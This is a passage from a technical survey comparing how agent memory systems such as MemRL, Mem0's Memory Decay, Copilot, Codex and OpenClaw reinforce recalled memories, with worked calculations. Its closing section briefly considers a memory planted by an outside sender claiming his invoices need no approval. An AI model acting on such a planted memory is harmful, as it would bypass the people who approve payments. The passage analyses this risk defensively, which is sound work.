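CoEvo-Mem beat the next-best system by 1.1 to 7.5 points in all six comparisons on programming, science questions, tool use and similar tasks. On LoCoMo it answered 81.7% of questions correctly, against 76.8% for the runner-up. Removing the links and the spread of credit lowered its score by 4.8 points on average. That version still updated the value of each recalled memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning values. Ye and colleagues also froze the memories during testing, so the scores don't show how the loop behaves over months of use.

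### Recall still pays when most tasks succeed

MemRL gives no fixed bonus for recall, but recall can still raise the Q of a memory that contributes nothing. The average reward measures how often the agent succeeds with the memory present, not how much the memory adds. The agent solved 86% of the database tasks without any memory. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a useless memory recalled only for such tasks would receive an average reward of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. Its Q would rise toward 0.72, while the Q of an equally useless memory that the agent never recalled would stay at 0.

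The z-scores can magnify this advantage. If the agent recalls five of ten new candidates and succeeds, those five have a Q of 0.3 and the other five have 0, which gives z-scores of 1 and −1. For a later request with the same candidates, an unrecalled memory has to be two standard deviations more similar to the request to rank above a recalled one. The gap would be just as large if the Q values were 0.03 and 0. Min-max scaling in Generative Agents stretches small differences in recency in a similar way.

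On hard tasks the effect reverses. Without memory, the agent correctly answered only 35.7% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a useless memory would average −0.29 and be valued below untried memories. Because new memories start at 0, the reversal happens when the success rate falls below 50%. Subtracting the usual success rate for that kind of task from each reward would remove most of this bias, but MemRL's update doesn't do this.

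### Memories that are never recalled

An outcome can correct only a memory that the agent has used. Suppose MemRL has room for one memory, and two candidates are always equally similar to the request. The agent has been using one that leads to success 90% of the time and has never tried the other, which would lead to success 98% of the time. The agent will keep using the first memory as long as that memory's Q stays above 0.

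Two failures in a row always push the recalled memory's Q below 0, even from a perfect 1. At a 90% success rate, that takes 110 recalls on average, so the better memory does eventually get a trial, but the wait may be long. If it fails that first trial, its Q drops to −0.3 and stays there until the other memory's Q falls lower still. Three failures in a row would be enough, and they take 1,110 recalls on average, but some other sequences would get there sooner. An unlucky first result can therefore keep a good memory out of use for a long time. A memory that never passes the similarity filter is never tried.

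MemRL has no bonus for untried memories. Zhang and colleagues describe the similarity term as its source of exploration, because it can retrieve memories regardless of their value. Tan and colleagues add random noise to the reranker's scores during selection. If two memories' scores differ by 1, the noise puts the lower one ahead 27% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 5% of the time. Memories just below the cutoff therefore have a chance of being selected, but only if they are among the 20 that the similarity search returned.

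CoEvo-Mem's links let an unrecalled memory gain value from successful neighbours, but they can also lower the value of a memory that the agent has never tried. A memory without links isn't affected by these updates. Ye and colleagues use random exploration while training the router, by varying the balance between meaning and keywords, but the software doesn't update the memories' values during that phase. If the variation brings up a neglected memory that turns out to be useful, the router may learn from it, but the memory's own value stays the same.

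Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, use a more systematic form of exploration. Their controller, MemCon, chooses among operations such as retrieving a few memories, retrieving many, reusing a plan or forgetting. It picks the operation with the highest

$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}}$$

where N is the number of decisions made in this kind of situation, N_a is how often the controller has chosen operation a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An untried operation has an infinite bonus, so the controller tries each one before it relies on their values. This works for a short list of operations, but a store of 10,000 memories would need 10,000 trials for every kind of situation. Anand and colleagues' bonus for seldom retrieved memories applies a similar idea to the memories themselves.

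### Credit for being present

MemRL puts three or five memories in the context window and gives them all the same reward, even if the model used only one. A vague memory that often appears beside good ones will therefore receive high rewards too. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit by comparing results with and without each contributor. For five memories, a full comparison would require running the task with all 32 possible combinations.

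Citations and contribution scores take less computation, but both rely on a language model's judgment. Tan and colleagues checked the citations with a second model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, which agreed with 89.4% of the "useful" labels and 87.2% of the "not useful" ones. Both models belong to the same family, so they may make the same mistakes. A memory can also help by keeping something out of the answer. If a peanut allergy leads the agent to leave satay off a menu, the answer may have nothing to cite, and the allergy memory gets −1. A cited memory gets 1 even if the answer is wrong.

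CoEvo-Mem multiplies each memory's contribution score, u, by the task outcome, R, so the contribution score makes a difference only after a success. When a task fails completely, R × u is 0 for every memory, and a memory that misled the agent loses no more than an unused one with the same value. The shared average also gives some credit to memories that didn't contribute. With γ at 0.5, a memory that never contributes but always appears with four memories whose values stay at 1 would settle at 0.44 instead of 0.

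### Approval and agreement

H-MEM's reward depends on what the user thinks of the answer, which isn't always a good guide to whether the memory is accurate. Suppose the agent has stored a booking for a Wednesday flight, but the user is convinced it leaves on Tuesday. If the agent recalls the booking and the user objects, the correct memory loses weight. If the agent has stored a memory that the user's business plan is excellent, the user would probably approve of every answer it shaped. Sun and Zeng offer no safeguard against this, such as checking an objection against other records before lowering the weight.

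Automatic tests don't depend on the user's preferences, but they can have other errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that a checker that accepts wrong results can quickly give bad memories a high Q, and they propose deleting such memories once someone discovers the problem. For LoCoMo, where a language model has to judge the answers, Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the training rewards and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the final scores. Memories reinforced only because they led to answers that GPT-4o-mini favored would have had less of an advantage in the final scores.

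## Use-based ranking in commercial products: Mem0's Memory Decay

In MemRL and CoEvo-Mem, a memory's value changes only after a task succeeds or fails. The documented rules for commercial products are mostly simpler. Mem0, which sells a memory service for other developers' agents, introduced a ranking feature called Memory Decay in May 2026. It reinforces every memory that a search returns, whether or not the agent uses it. The feature is off by default, and developers enable it per project.

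### How Memory Decay ranks memories

The documentation, Mem0's *Memory Decay*, describes the following steps:

1. The search collects three times as many candidates as the developer asked for, and never fewer than 50 if the store has that many. A request for 5 memories therefore draws on 50 candidates, and a request for 20 draws on 60. If the developer has set a minimum relevance score, it applies here.
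2. The software multiplies each candidate's relevance score by a number between 0.3 and 1.5, which depends on when and how often earlier searches returned the memory.
3. It sorts the candidates by this product and returns the top k. The score that the developer sees can't exceed 1, but the sorting uses the full product.
4. It adds the current time to the access history of each returned memory. The history keeps only the latest 20 accesses.

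Mem0 publishes ranges for the multiplier but no formula. A newly stored memory starts at about 1.5, the same as a memory that a search has just returned. A single access therefore brings a memory close to the maximum, and the number of accesses can mainly affect how slowly the multiplier falls afterwards. Mem0 records individual access times and refers to a memory's "activation", so the formula may resemble ACT-R's sum over past uses, though this is a guess.

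Because the access history is capped at 20 entries, a memory that an agent recalls once a month for a year and then 20 times in one afternoon keeps only the afternoon's accesses. No formula could then use that history to distinguish it from a memory recalled only that afternoon.

Memories from before the switch have no access history, so Mem0 treats the date of the event they describe as their one past access, or the date of their last update if they have no event date. An earlier version of the documentation described using only the update date. The change matters for lasting facts with old dates. For example, an allergy record that carries the date of a reaction in 2019 now starts near 0.3, even if someone edited it last week.

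### A fivefold limit

Let r be a memory's relevance score and m its multiplier. Memory A ranks above memory B if

$$r_A\,m_A > r_B\,m_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{r_B}{r_A} < \frac{m_A}{m_B} \le \frac{1.5}{0.3} = 5$$

Past use can therefore make up for at most a fivefold difference in relevance. The limit for a given pair depends on how long the rival has been idle. The last column gives the limit when A has the full multiplier of 1.5:

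| Rival's last access | Rival's multiplier | How many times as relevant the rival can be and still rank lower |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier today | 1.2–1.4 | 1.07–1.25 |
| A few days ago | 0.6–1.0 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Weeks ago | 0.4–0.6 | 2.5–3.75 |
| Many months ago | 0.3 | 5 |

This ceiling holds however often the agent recalls a memory, but it is high. A memory at the lowest multiplier scores at most 0.30, even with a perfect relevance of 1, so a memory that a search has just returned outranks it with any relevance above 0.20. In announcing the feature, Mem0 nevertheless wrote that the fivefold spread never outweighs relevance: "Strong matches still win even when they're old."

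Relevance scores within a pool of candidates seldom differ by a factor of five. If they range from 0.6 to 0.8, the best match scores 1.33 times as high as the worst, and a few days without use are enough to rank it last. In a large store, relevance mainly determines which memories enter the pool of 50, and past use can determine most of the order within it. In a store of fewer than 50 memories, every memory above the developer's minimum score is a candidate, whatever its topic.

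The number of results requested also affects the feedback. If an agent has only eight memories and always requests ten, each search reinforces every memory above the minimum score, and past use hardly changes the order of results.

### Mem0's test with eight memories

Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* reports a small test that the company ran itself. Mem0 stored the same eight memories in two projects, one with decay off and one with decay on. It then ran 12 rounds of warm-up searches on the second project to build up an access history, waited eight seconds for the updates to finish, and put the same questions to both projects.

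| Question about | Rank and score of the expected memory, decay off | Rank and score, decay on |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast preference | 2nd, 0.3136 | 1st, 0.4694 |
| Active project | 2nd, 0.2935 | 1st, 0.4394 |
| Open support ticket | 1st, 0.3386 | 1st, 0.5070 |
| Penicillin allergy | 1st, 0.3179 | not in the top five |

Decay moved the correct memory to first place in two of four cases, not three as Mem0's summary says, because the support ticket was already first. With decay off, the scores within a pair were almost equal. The outdated breakfast preference led the current one by 0.0008, and the open ticket led the old one by 0.0001. With decay on, the outdated breakfast preference's score fell from 0.3144 to 0.1259, and it ranked fifth, 0.34 behind the current one.

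With decay on, the user's allergy dropped out of the top five results for the fourth question, so an agent that received those results would have had no warning to pass on. The top result, with a score of 0.3920, was a trivia article about the discovery of penicillin, for which Mem0 had built up an access history. If the article had the maximum multiplier, its relevance was about 0.26, and the allergy record was roughly 20% more relevant.

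The article alone can't explain the fall, because five memories have to rank above another to push it out of the top five. The code Mem0 shows contains three pairs of memories, about breakfast, projects and support tickets. If the full test used these six plus the two about penicillin, at least four memories on unrelated subjects outranked the allergy record on the allergy question. On the breakfast question, the old preference came fifth, so three memories unrelated to breakfast must also have ranked above it. At the lowest multiplier, the allergy record would score 0.095, and a memory just retrieved by another search can beat that with a relevance of 0.064.

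The test shows that decay can drop a result from the list the agent receives. According to the documentation, decay never drops a result that would otherwise surface, but that is true only of the pool of candidates.

### The warm-up chose the winners

The three expected memories that came first each scored about 1.497 times as high with decay on as with it off. This is close to the documented maximum of 1.5, so the test is good evidence that the multiplier works as described. It is much weaker evidence that decay finds current facts, because the warm-up searches determined which memories had been retrieved recently. Mem0 acknowledges that decay amplified whatever the warm-up had retrieved most. Twelve rounds of searches that returned the outdated breakfast preference would presumably have put it first by an equally wide margin.

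The printed code is a shortened version of the test, with six memories, three questions and nothing about penicillin, and it would probably not reproduce the result. It stores all the memories within moments of each other, so each should start with a multiplier of about 1.5. Its warm-up repeats the test questions and retrieves one memory per search. Based on Mem0's own scores, the first breakfast search would most likely return the outdated preference, which led by 0.0008, and every later round would reinforce it. In the reported test, the outdated preference also had a multiplier of about 0.40, which the documentation associates with weeks without use. The full test must therefore have set up the memories' histories differently, perhaps by giving the outdated ones older dates.

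Warm-up searches that return only one memory also exaggerate the contrast. An assistant that retrieves five memories would usually get both breakfast preferences when asked about breakfast, and both would then count as recently accessed. Their multipliers would stay similar, so the ranking would again depend on a margin of 0.0008.

A more informative test would let the histories build up through ordinary use and compare the answers as well as the ranks. Mem0 suggests that its customers do something similar by running five to ten real queries against two copies of a project for 48 hours and looking at cases where outdated results do harm rather than at averages. But two days is short for a multiplier that takes months to reach its minimum. A lasting fact that the agent needs every few weeks might drop in the ranking only after the trial ends.

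### When Mem0 recommends it

Mem0 argues for the feature by first noting that embeddings don't account for time. Two memories that say nearly the same thing get nearly the same score, even if one has been out of date for six months, and such pairs accumulate as a store grows. Mem0 considers a memory's age a weak indicator of its usefulness and repeated retrieval a stronger one. With decay on, however, the feature itself causes some of the repeated retrieval.

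Mem0 recommends decay for long-running agents whose users' needs change over time. A coding agent should favour the current project over last quarter's, a personal assistant should favour this month's breakfast order over a single café visit last year, and a support bot should favour the open ticket over a similar one closed long ago. In each case the older memory is still true but less likely to be needed.

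For other uses, Mem0 advises developers to leave decay off:

- Some facts hold until someone revokes them, such as allergies, legal commitments, security credentials and accessibility needs.
- Sessions that last an hour and then reset don't accumulate enough history to go stale.
- An application that already weights memories by recency would apply two such biases at once.

Decay is also the wrong tool for facts that have become false, such as a former employer or an old address, because each retrieval renews them. Mem0 describes decay as "a ranking bias, not truth maintenance," and recommends retrieving all versions of a fact, sorting them by creation date and working out which is current.

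Most assistants store both kinds of memory, such as a user's breakfast order and their penicillin allergy, so neither setting of a project-wide switch suits everything they store. Mem0 plans to let categories such as health carry more weight, which would address this problem. Until then, a developer can keep critical facts in a separate project with decay off, or include them in every prompt without a search, as Letta does with its memory blocks.

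### GitHub Copilot: use that postpones deletion

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores facts about a code repository, each with citations to the lines of code that support it. In the design GitHub (2026) published in January, an agent starts each session with the repository's most recent memories in its prompt. Before relying on a memory, the agent checks the cited lines. If they still support the memory and it seems useful, the agent's instructions encourage it to store the memory again, which refreshes the timestamp.

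This is a positive feedback loop, because recent memories enter the prompt and the useful ones become recent again. Unlike Mem0's loop, it includes separate tests of accuracy and usefulness. Once newer memories have pushed a fact out of the prompt, the published design returns it only if an agent discovers the fact again. GitHub planned to add a search tool, which would give agents another way to retrieve it.

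Use can also delay deletion. In March, GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that memories expire after 28 days, without mentioning renewal. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot deletes a fact or preference after 28 days without use, and the timer "may reset" when Copilot validates and uses the entry.

If every such use does reset the timer, and uses come at random moments at an average rate of r per day, a memory's expected lifetime in days is

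$$\frac{e^{28r}-1}{r}$$

That means a fact used once a week would last about a year, one used every two weeks about three months, and one used every 30 days about 46 days. Unlike in MemoryBank, earlier uses add no lasting protection in Copilot, so rarely needed facts are at risk however long they have been useful. For example, the procedure for a yearly security certificate renewal would disappear before the next renewal.

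Microsoft's code editor VS Code uses the same memory service. According to its documentation, an agent can upvote a memory it has verified instead of storing a duplicate, and can downvote an outdated one and store a correction. Asking the agent to forget a memory downvotes the memory but does not delete it. The documentation does not describe how votes affect later retrieval.

GitHub tested memory on real users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none. Feedback on automated code reviews was positive 77% of the time with memories and 75% without. Both differences were highly significant, but they reflect the benefit of having memories at all. Testing whether renewal through use helps would require two groups with memories, only one of which renews them when they are used.

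### Codex and OpenClaw: use that promotes a memory

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a memory's past use affects whether the agent will have it in later sessions. The feature is off by default. When a session starts, a background process extracts memories from earlier sessions and saves them in a database. A second process selects a limited number and has an agent combine them into the files that Codex reads. According to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), part of the open-source code's documentation, the second process ignores memories that have gone unused for longer than a set number of days and ranks the rest by usage count. It breaks ties by date of last use, or by date of creation for memories that Codex has never used.

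According to Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), a memory's use count rises only when Codex cites the memory in an answer. Citation is a better test of use than retrieval alone, and it resembles the reward in Reflective Memory Management, but an uncited memory is not penalized.

Because the ranking compares citation counts first, recency cannot make up for having even one fewer citation. A memory with 12 citations, the latest three weeks ago, ranks above one with 11 citations and the latest today, provided that both are within the permitted number of days. A memory from yesterday's session with no citations yet ranks below every memory that has one. If the cited memories fill all the places, the new one stays out of the files, so it seems to have no chance of earning its first citation. Places open up only when established memories go unused for too long. The count has no saturation,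 so the time limit is the main check on the advantage of established memories. OpenAI's *Memories* advises users to keep any rule that must always apply in the project's own documents.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, promotes short-term notes to a long-term file called MEMORY.md. By default it runs the process every night at three. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* lists the weights in the promotion score:

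| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average relevance when retrieved | 0.30 |
| Frequency | 0.24 |
| Number of different queries that found the note | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
| Density of concept tags | 0.06 |

The first three signals depend at least partly on past searches, and their weights total 0.69. In an earlier version, OpenClaw recorded every search hit and gave frequency a weight of 0.35. Frequency now counts several kinds of short-term signal. A note must also meet separate minimums for its score, its recall count and the number of different queries, so a note that no search has found can't qualify, even if it rates highly on other signals.

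Several of these rules limit the feedback. Twenty repetitions of one query raise a note's frequency but count as a single query for diversity, and a burst on one day doesn't raise recurrence. OpenClaw also removes recalled text from conversation transcripts before extracting new notes, so that it doesn't store a search result as a new memory. This blocks the most direct form of write-back, but the agent's replies may still repeat a recalled fact in other words, and OpenClaw accepts notes that derive from the agent.

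After promotion, a language model decides whether to add the note to MEMORY.md, merge it with an existing entry or replace an entry with it. The software rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the earlier entries. This protects old entries from a single bad run, but also slows the removal of outdated entries when there are many. According to OpenClaw's earlier documentation, the process was once optional. It is now on by default, so searches can affect long-term memory without the user having chosen this.

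### ChatGPT: an unpublished ranking

On OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether retrieving a memory in ChatGPT makes it more likely to come up again (chiemi_baba, in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*). Another user replied that, according to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT uses recency and how often someone talks about a topic to select which memories stay "top of mind". That user added that the exact ranking didn't seem to be public.

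By that account, frequency means how often the user talks about a topic, not how often the software retrieves a memory. Retrieval can still raise this frequency if ChatGPT brings up an old topic and the user answers out of politeness.

The current help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, no longer contains the sentence about recency and frequency. It mentions "automatic prioritization" of saved memories without explaining the rule. Users can mark a source as relevant or not relevant, correct it, or ask ChatGPT not to mention it again. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that keeps memories up to date by rewriting them. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement that the user went there. A ranking bonus for frequently recalled memories couldn't make that correction.

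## The designs compared on one example

On Monday at noon an agent stores two memories about the user's bicycle. Memory X is that the front tyre has a slow puncture, and memory Y is that the rear brake squeaks. On Tuesday at noon the user asks which pump to buy, and the agent recalls only X. The user later asks what to tell the repair shop, either on Wednesday at noon, 48 hours after storage, or at noon on Tuesday of the following week, eight days after storage. The two memories are equally important and equally relevant to this question.

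The figures below are new calculations from the published formulas, not measurements of running systems. They use days as the unit of time for MemoryBank, as Gupta and Hsu do, and ignore deletion at first. For LangChain, they use a decay rate of 0.01, which is still the default in Supermodel Tools' copy of the code (*time_weighted_retriever.py*). For the Digital Life Project, they assume one episode a day, a poignancy of 5 and the same constants as before (a = 0, k = 1).

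| Quantity | X, 48 hours | Y, 48 hours | X, 8 days | Y, 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents, recency before scaling | 0.887 | 0.786 | 0.431 | 0.382 |
| LangChain, recency term | 0.786 | 0.617 | 0.185 | 0.145 |
| MemoryBank, retention | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| Digital Life Project, forgetting factor | 0.951 | 0.819 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| MemX, weighted recency and count | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.216 | 0.208 |

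MemGPT ranks archived texts by similarity alone, so X and Y tie at both times. Mem0's documented ranges give only rough limits. If on Wednesday X still counts as touched today (1.2 to 1.4) and Y counts as idle for a few days (0.6 to 1.0), X's multiplier is between 1.2 and 2.3 times Y's. By the following Tuesday, X has been idle for seven days and Y for eight, so their multipliers are probably close. X's multiplier can never exceed five times Y's.

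### Ratios and differences

A plain clock reset with exponential decay keeps the ratio of X to Y fixed. If recency shrinks by a factor λ per hour, then t hours after storage

$$\frac{X}{Y} = \frac{\lambda^{\,t-24}}{\lambda^{\,t}} = \lambda^{-24}$$

and t drops out. The ratio is 1.13 for Generative Agents and 1.27 for LangChain, on Wednesday and at any later time. The difference shrinks, from 0.100 to 0.049 in the first case and from 0.168 to 0.040 in the second. Since LangChain adds recency to similarity, only the difference counts, and the effect of Tuesday's recall fades. If LangChain multiplied the two instead, X would keep a 27% advantage for as long as the agent recalled neither memory.

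The ratio stays fixed only under exponential decay. Under Mnemex's default power law, with a half-life of three days, elapsed time alone would put X ahead by a factor of 1.25 on Wednesday and 1.10 a week later.

In MemoryBank the recall also raises X's strength from 1 to 2, so X decays at half the speed of Y. With t in days since storage, the ratio is

$$\frac{X}{Y} = \frac{e^{-(t-1)/2}}{e^{-t}} = e^{(t+1)/2}$$

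which is 4.5 on Wednesday and 90 the following Tuesday. The clock reset accounts for a constant factor of 2.7. The rest comes from the added strength, whose share grows from 1.6 to 33. The difference still shrinks, from 0.47 to 0.03, because both retentions approach zero.

MemoryBank uses retention to decide which memories to delete, so the 90 never affects a ranking. With the threshold of 0.1 assumed earlier, it deletes Y on Wednesday evening and X early on Sunday. Both are therefore gone before the following Tuesday, the day for which the retentions were given. The recall keeps X in the store 3.3 days longer.

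The Digital Life Project has the same kind of growing ratio in its ranking. X leads by 16% on Wednesday and 57% the following Tuesday, so a single recall matters more the longer the agent goes without recalling either memory. The ratio stops growing when Y's factor falls below the threshold. If the threshold is also 0.1, this happens after 23 days, when X leads by a factor of 3.3.

Min-max scaling can restore a difference that decay has shrunk. How much it restores depends on the other memories in the character's stream:

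| Other memories in the stream | X's scaled lead, 48 hours | X's scaled lead, 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| None older than Y or newer than X's recall | 1 | 1 |
| One brand-new, none older than Y | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| One brand-new, one idle for many months | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In the first case, X and Y are the two extremes. This case is rare in the simulated town because a character there observes something new all the time. A personal assistant that nobody has spoken to for a week is much closer to this case.

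MemX also rescales. As Sun describes it, the software adds up the weighted factors, then converts the totals to z-scores and passes them through an S-shaped function. Unlike the scaling in Generative Agents, which is applied to each component before adding, this step can't change the ranking, because a higher total stays higher throughout.

### Ten recalls instead of one

The agent now recalls X at noon every day for ten days. A third memory, Z, is as old as X, but the agent recalls it only once, at noon on the tenth day. X and Z then have the same last-access time, so any difference between them comes from a count of recalls. The table shows both memories one day and one week after the tenth day's recall, again without deletion.

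| Quantity | X, a day later | Z, a day later | X, a week later | Z, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents, recency before scaling | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| LangChain, recency term | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| MemoryBank, retention | 0.913 | 0.607 | 0.529 | 0.030 |
| Digital Life Project, forgetting factor | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.705 |
| MemX, weighted recency and count | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.216 |

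Under LangChain's formula, frequent recalls keep X ahead of Z only until the tenth day. Just before noon that day, X leads by 0.70 because Z has not been recalled since it was stored. Z's one recall then closes the whole gap, and X's nine earlier recalls have no remaining effect.

MemoryBank counts all ten recalls of X. X can now go 25 days without a recall before it is removed, and Z fewer than five. In practice, MemoryBank would have removed Z on the third day, when its retention fell below the threshold of 0.1, so Z could not have been recalled on the tenth.

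In MemX, the nine extra recalls add 0.0085 points. This addition doesn't fade, but recency has a much larger effect. A day after the shared recall, a memory stored with X and never recalled scores 0.062 lower than X, and 0.050 of that difference comes from recency. For a pair like the original X and Y, the two effects are closer in size. On Wednesday, one recall adds 0.0035 through the recall count and 0.0056 through recency. Only the recency part shrinks over time, so the count contributes more from about the 23rd day after storage.

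If the ranges Mem0 documents for its multiplier hold for any number of accesses, ten accesses instead of one can raise the multiplier by at most a factor of 1.17 on the day of the last access (1.4/1.2) and 1.67 a few days later (1.0/0.6). Most of the multiplier's fivefold range must therefore come from idle time.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* also uses a logarithmic count, but its memories fade within hours, so X and Y would probably both be gone before the user asks about the pump.

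### How much more relevant Y has to be

So far X and Y have matched the repair-shop question equally well. Suppose now that Y, the squeaking brake, matches it better, and that the agent has room for only one of them. X has a cosine similarity of 0.50, and the similarities in the store run from 0.20 to 0.80, so Y can lead by at most 0.30. The table gives the lead at which the two tie, above which the agent picks Y.

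| Ranking rule | Lead Y needs, 48 hours | Lead Y needs, 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Generative Agents, one brand-new memory, none older than Y | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Generative Agents, none older than Y or newer than X's recall | X always wins | X always wins |
| Digital Life Project | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| MemoryBank, as long as both memories exist | 0 | – |
| MemGPT | 0 | 0 |

In a test on Wednesday, LangChain would be more strongly biased towards recalled memories than the Digital Life Project, but in a test the following Tuesday it would be less strongly biased. A single measurement at one delay is therefore little evidence of which design has the stronger feedback.

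The weights matter as much as the clock. The version for coding agents in *Measure Before You Manage* gives recency a lower weight, which would turn the 0.28 in the table into 0.05. Y could then win with a lead of 0.10, even if no object were older than Y or newer than X's recall. That version scales over the current candidates, which include old objects that the selector has already replaced with pointers, so a stale object is usually at the bottom of the scale.

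In MemoryBank, the lead Y needs to win changes abruptly. Until Wednesday evening, any lead is enough. After that the store no longer contains Y, so X wins on any question until early Sunday, when it becomes impossible for either to win.

MemX needs a separate calculation because its semantic factor comes from merging two search rankings. Each search gives a memory 1/(60 + rank), and the software adds the two values. X's lead in the other terms can offset a semantic factor up to 0.020 lower than Y's on Wednesday and up to 0.018 lower the following Tuesday. If the factor is scaled so that first place in both searches counts as 1, X beats a first-placed Y from second place in both searches but loses from third. After ten daily recalls, X would still win from tenth place, and a memory recalled only once, on the tenth day, would win from ninth. Without scaling, the factor could be at most 0.033,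 and on Wednesday X would win from 97th place in both searches. The strength of a recall bonus therefore depends on the scale of the relevance term as well as on the weights.

MemX returns at most one memory for each combination of type and tags, so that a group of near-identical records can't fill the results. If both bicycle memories have the type "fact" and the tag "bike", and the rule keeps the higher-scoring one, X's lead of 0.009 excludes Y even when the agent asks for five memories. The search then resets X's clock and raises its count. Over ten such searches, one a day, the semantic lead Y needs to outscore X grows from 0.020 to 0.139.

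For Mem0, the required lead is a ratio. With the multipliers from the company's own test, the outdated breakfast preference would have needed 3.7 times the current one's relevance to rank first. That would be a relevance score of 1.17, so it could not have ranked first even with a perfect match, which scores 1. Mem0 applies the multiplier after any reranking, in which a second model rescores the candidates, so a better relevance model can overcome the multiplier only by spreading the candidates' scores further apart.

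### When a recall lowers the score

In Hu and colleagues' design, recalling a memory lowers its later score instead of raising it. If the maximum penalty is 0.5 and half of it applies after five appearances (illustrative values), Tuesday's search multiplies X's score by 0.917. At a similarity of 0.50, X then loses to any Y with a similarity above 0.458. After ten appearances, the multiplier is 0.667. The formula doesn't include time, so these values are the same on Wednesday, the following Tuesday and a year later.

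Y gains from this although nothing about Y has changed. Hu and colleagues likewise note that memories that have never come up in a search can rise when their competitors sink. They found larger improvements near the top of the results and a smaller one when the search returned much more of the candidate pool. That fits the bicycle example, where the order of X and Y stops mattering once the agent has room for both.

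Their main method is more selective than the simple count. A language model, trained on another model's judgments, decides which retrieved memories to penalize. Across five memory systems and three benchmarks, this raised answer scores in all 15 comparisons, by 0.70 to 3.37 points. The simple count had mixed results on MemBench, a benchmark of personal memory, as it had on GroupMem. On MemBench, it lowered accuracy by 0.64 points for a plain keyword search and raised it by 2.09 points for Mem0. These tests compare a penalty with each system's usual ranking, so they don't measure how much harm a bonus for the same memories would do.

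In Simsek's design, recall raises or lowers a memory's score depending on the outcome of the task. The score is the share of successes among the tasks for which the agent retrieved the memory, with each task weighted by how much the memory influenced the agent. A memory that has never been retrieved scores 0.5. After X's first recall, its score becomes 1 if the agent recommends the right pump and 0 if it fails. The weight doesn't affect this first result because it cancels out when there is only one task. Seven successes in ten equally weighted recalls would give X a score of 0.7, lower than the 1 it would have after a single lucky success. Y stays at 0.5 throughout, and no score changes with time alone.

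### All the rules side by side

A retention of 0.607, a recency term of 0.786 and a multiplier of 1.5 have no common scale. Retention is compared with a deletion threshold, a recency term is added to a score, and a multiplier scales relevance. X's lead of 0.009 in MemX can change which memory the agent sees, while its lead of 0.47 in MemoryBank, though about fifty times as large, has no effect on ranking. Ranking rules can still be compared in terms of relevance, provided that they use the same embeddings and questions, and deletion rules in terms of lifetime.

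In the table, "size" is X's lead over Y at 48 hours and at 8 days, except where noted. The last column is about the advantage that a recall leaves, not the memory itself. The entries for MemoryOS, FadeMem and MemRL use the rules and values given earlier.

| Design | What a recall changes | Where it acts | Positive feedback | Size | Ceiling | Fades without further recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
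| Generative Agents | Last-access time; reflections may repeat the text | Ranking | Yes | 0.47, then 0.08 points, with one brand-new memory and none older than Y | 1 point per memory; none on copies | Usually; not while X and Y are the extremes, and copies remain |
| LangChain | Last-access time | Ranking | Yes | 0.17, then 0.04 points | 1 point | Yes |
| *Measure Before You Manage*, adapted score | Time of last admission | Ranking | Yes | At most 0.5 of 5.5 points | 0.5 points | Usually; not while X and Y are the extremes |
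| MemoryBank | Last-recall time and strength | Deletion | Yes | 3.3 more days at a threshold of 0.1 | None on strength | Clock reset yes, strength no |
| Digital Life Project | Time of last recollection and count | Ranking and forgetting | Yes | 16%, then 57% | Factor of 1 in ranking; none on lifetime | No, the relative lead grows until Y drops out |
| MemX | Retrieval time and count | Ranking | Yes | 0.009, then 0.008 points | 0.25 points for the clock, 0.05 for the count | Clock yes, count no |
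| *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* | Access count, which raises strength | Deletion; optionally the precision of embeddings | Yes | About 4 more hours from the first recall | None, but growth is logarithmic | No |
| MemoryOS | Visit count and retrieval time | Eviction and promotion | Yes | About 1 point of heat per visit | None on the count | Count no, recency slowly |
| FadeMem | Access history and current strength | Rate of decay, layer and deletion | Yes | Frequency term rises from 0 to 0.5 at the first recall | 1 for the frequency term | Yes |
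| Mem0 Memory Decay | Access history, latest 20 entries | Ranking | Yes | No published formula | Fivefold | Yes |
| MemGPT | Nothing in the archived record; a copy enters the queue | Context window | Only through copies | Depends on what the model saves | Permanent visibility | Queue copy yes, saved copies no |
| MemRL | Value, after the task's outcome | Ranking | After rewards above the current value | 0.3 after a first success | 1 | No |
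| Simsek | Record of successes and failures | Ranking | After successes | Up or down by 0.5 after the first result | 1 | No |
| Hu and colleagues, simple count | Number of appearances in search results | Ranking | No, it lowers the score | 8% lower after one appearance, with the illustrative values | The maximum penalty | No |

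## What reinforcement does to mistaken, planted and goal-stating memories

The formulas for recency, counts and strength do not depend on whether a memory is true or who wrote it. Suppose an office assistant has stored four notes. The first says correctly that a supplier allows 30 days for payment. The second says the office closes at four on Fridays, when it really closes at five. The third, planted by a sender, says his invoices need no approval. The fourth states the goal of getting the team to move all its work to a new calendar. If the assistant recalls each note five times, MemoryBank's published rule gives all four a strength of 6, and each can then go almost 14 days without another recall. Their strengths would differ only if queries matched some notes more often than others.

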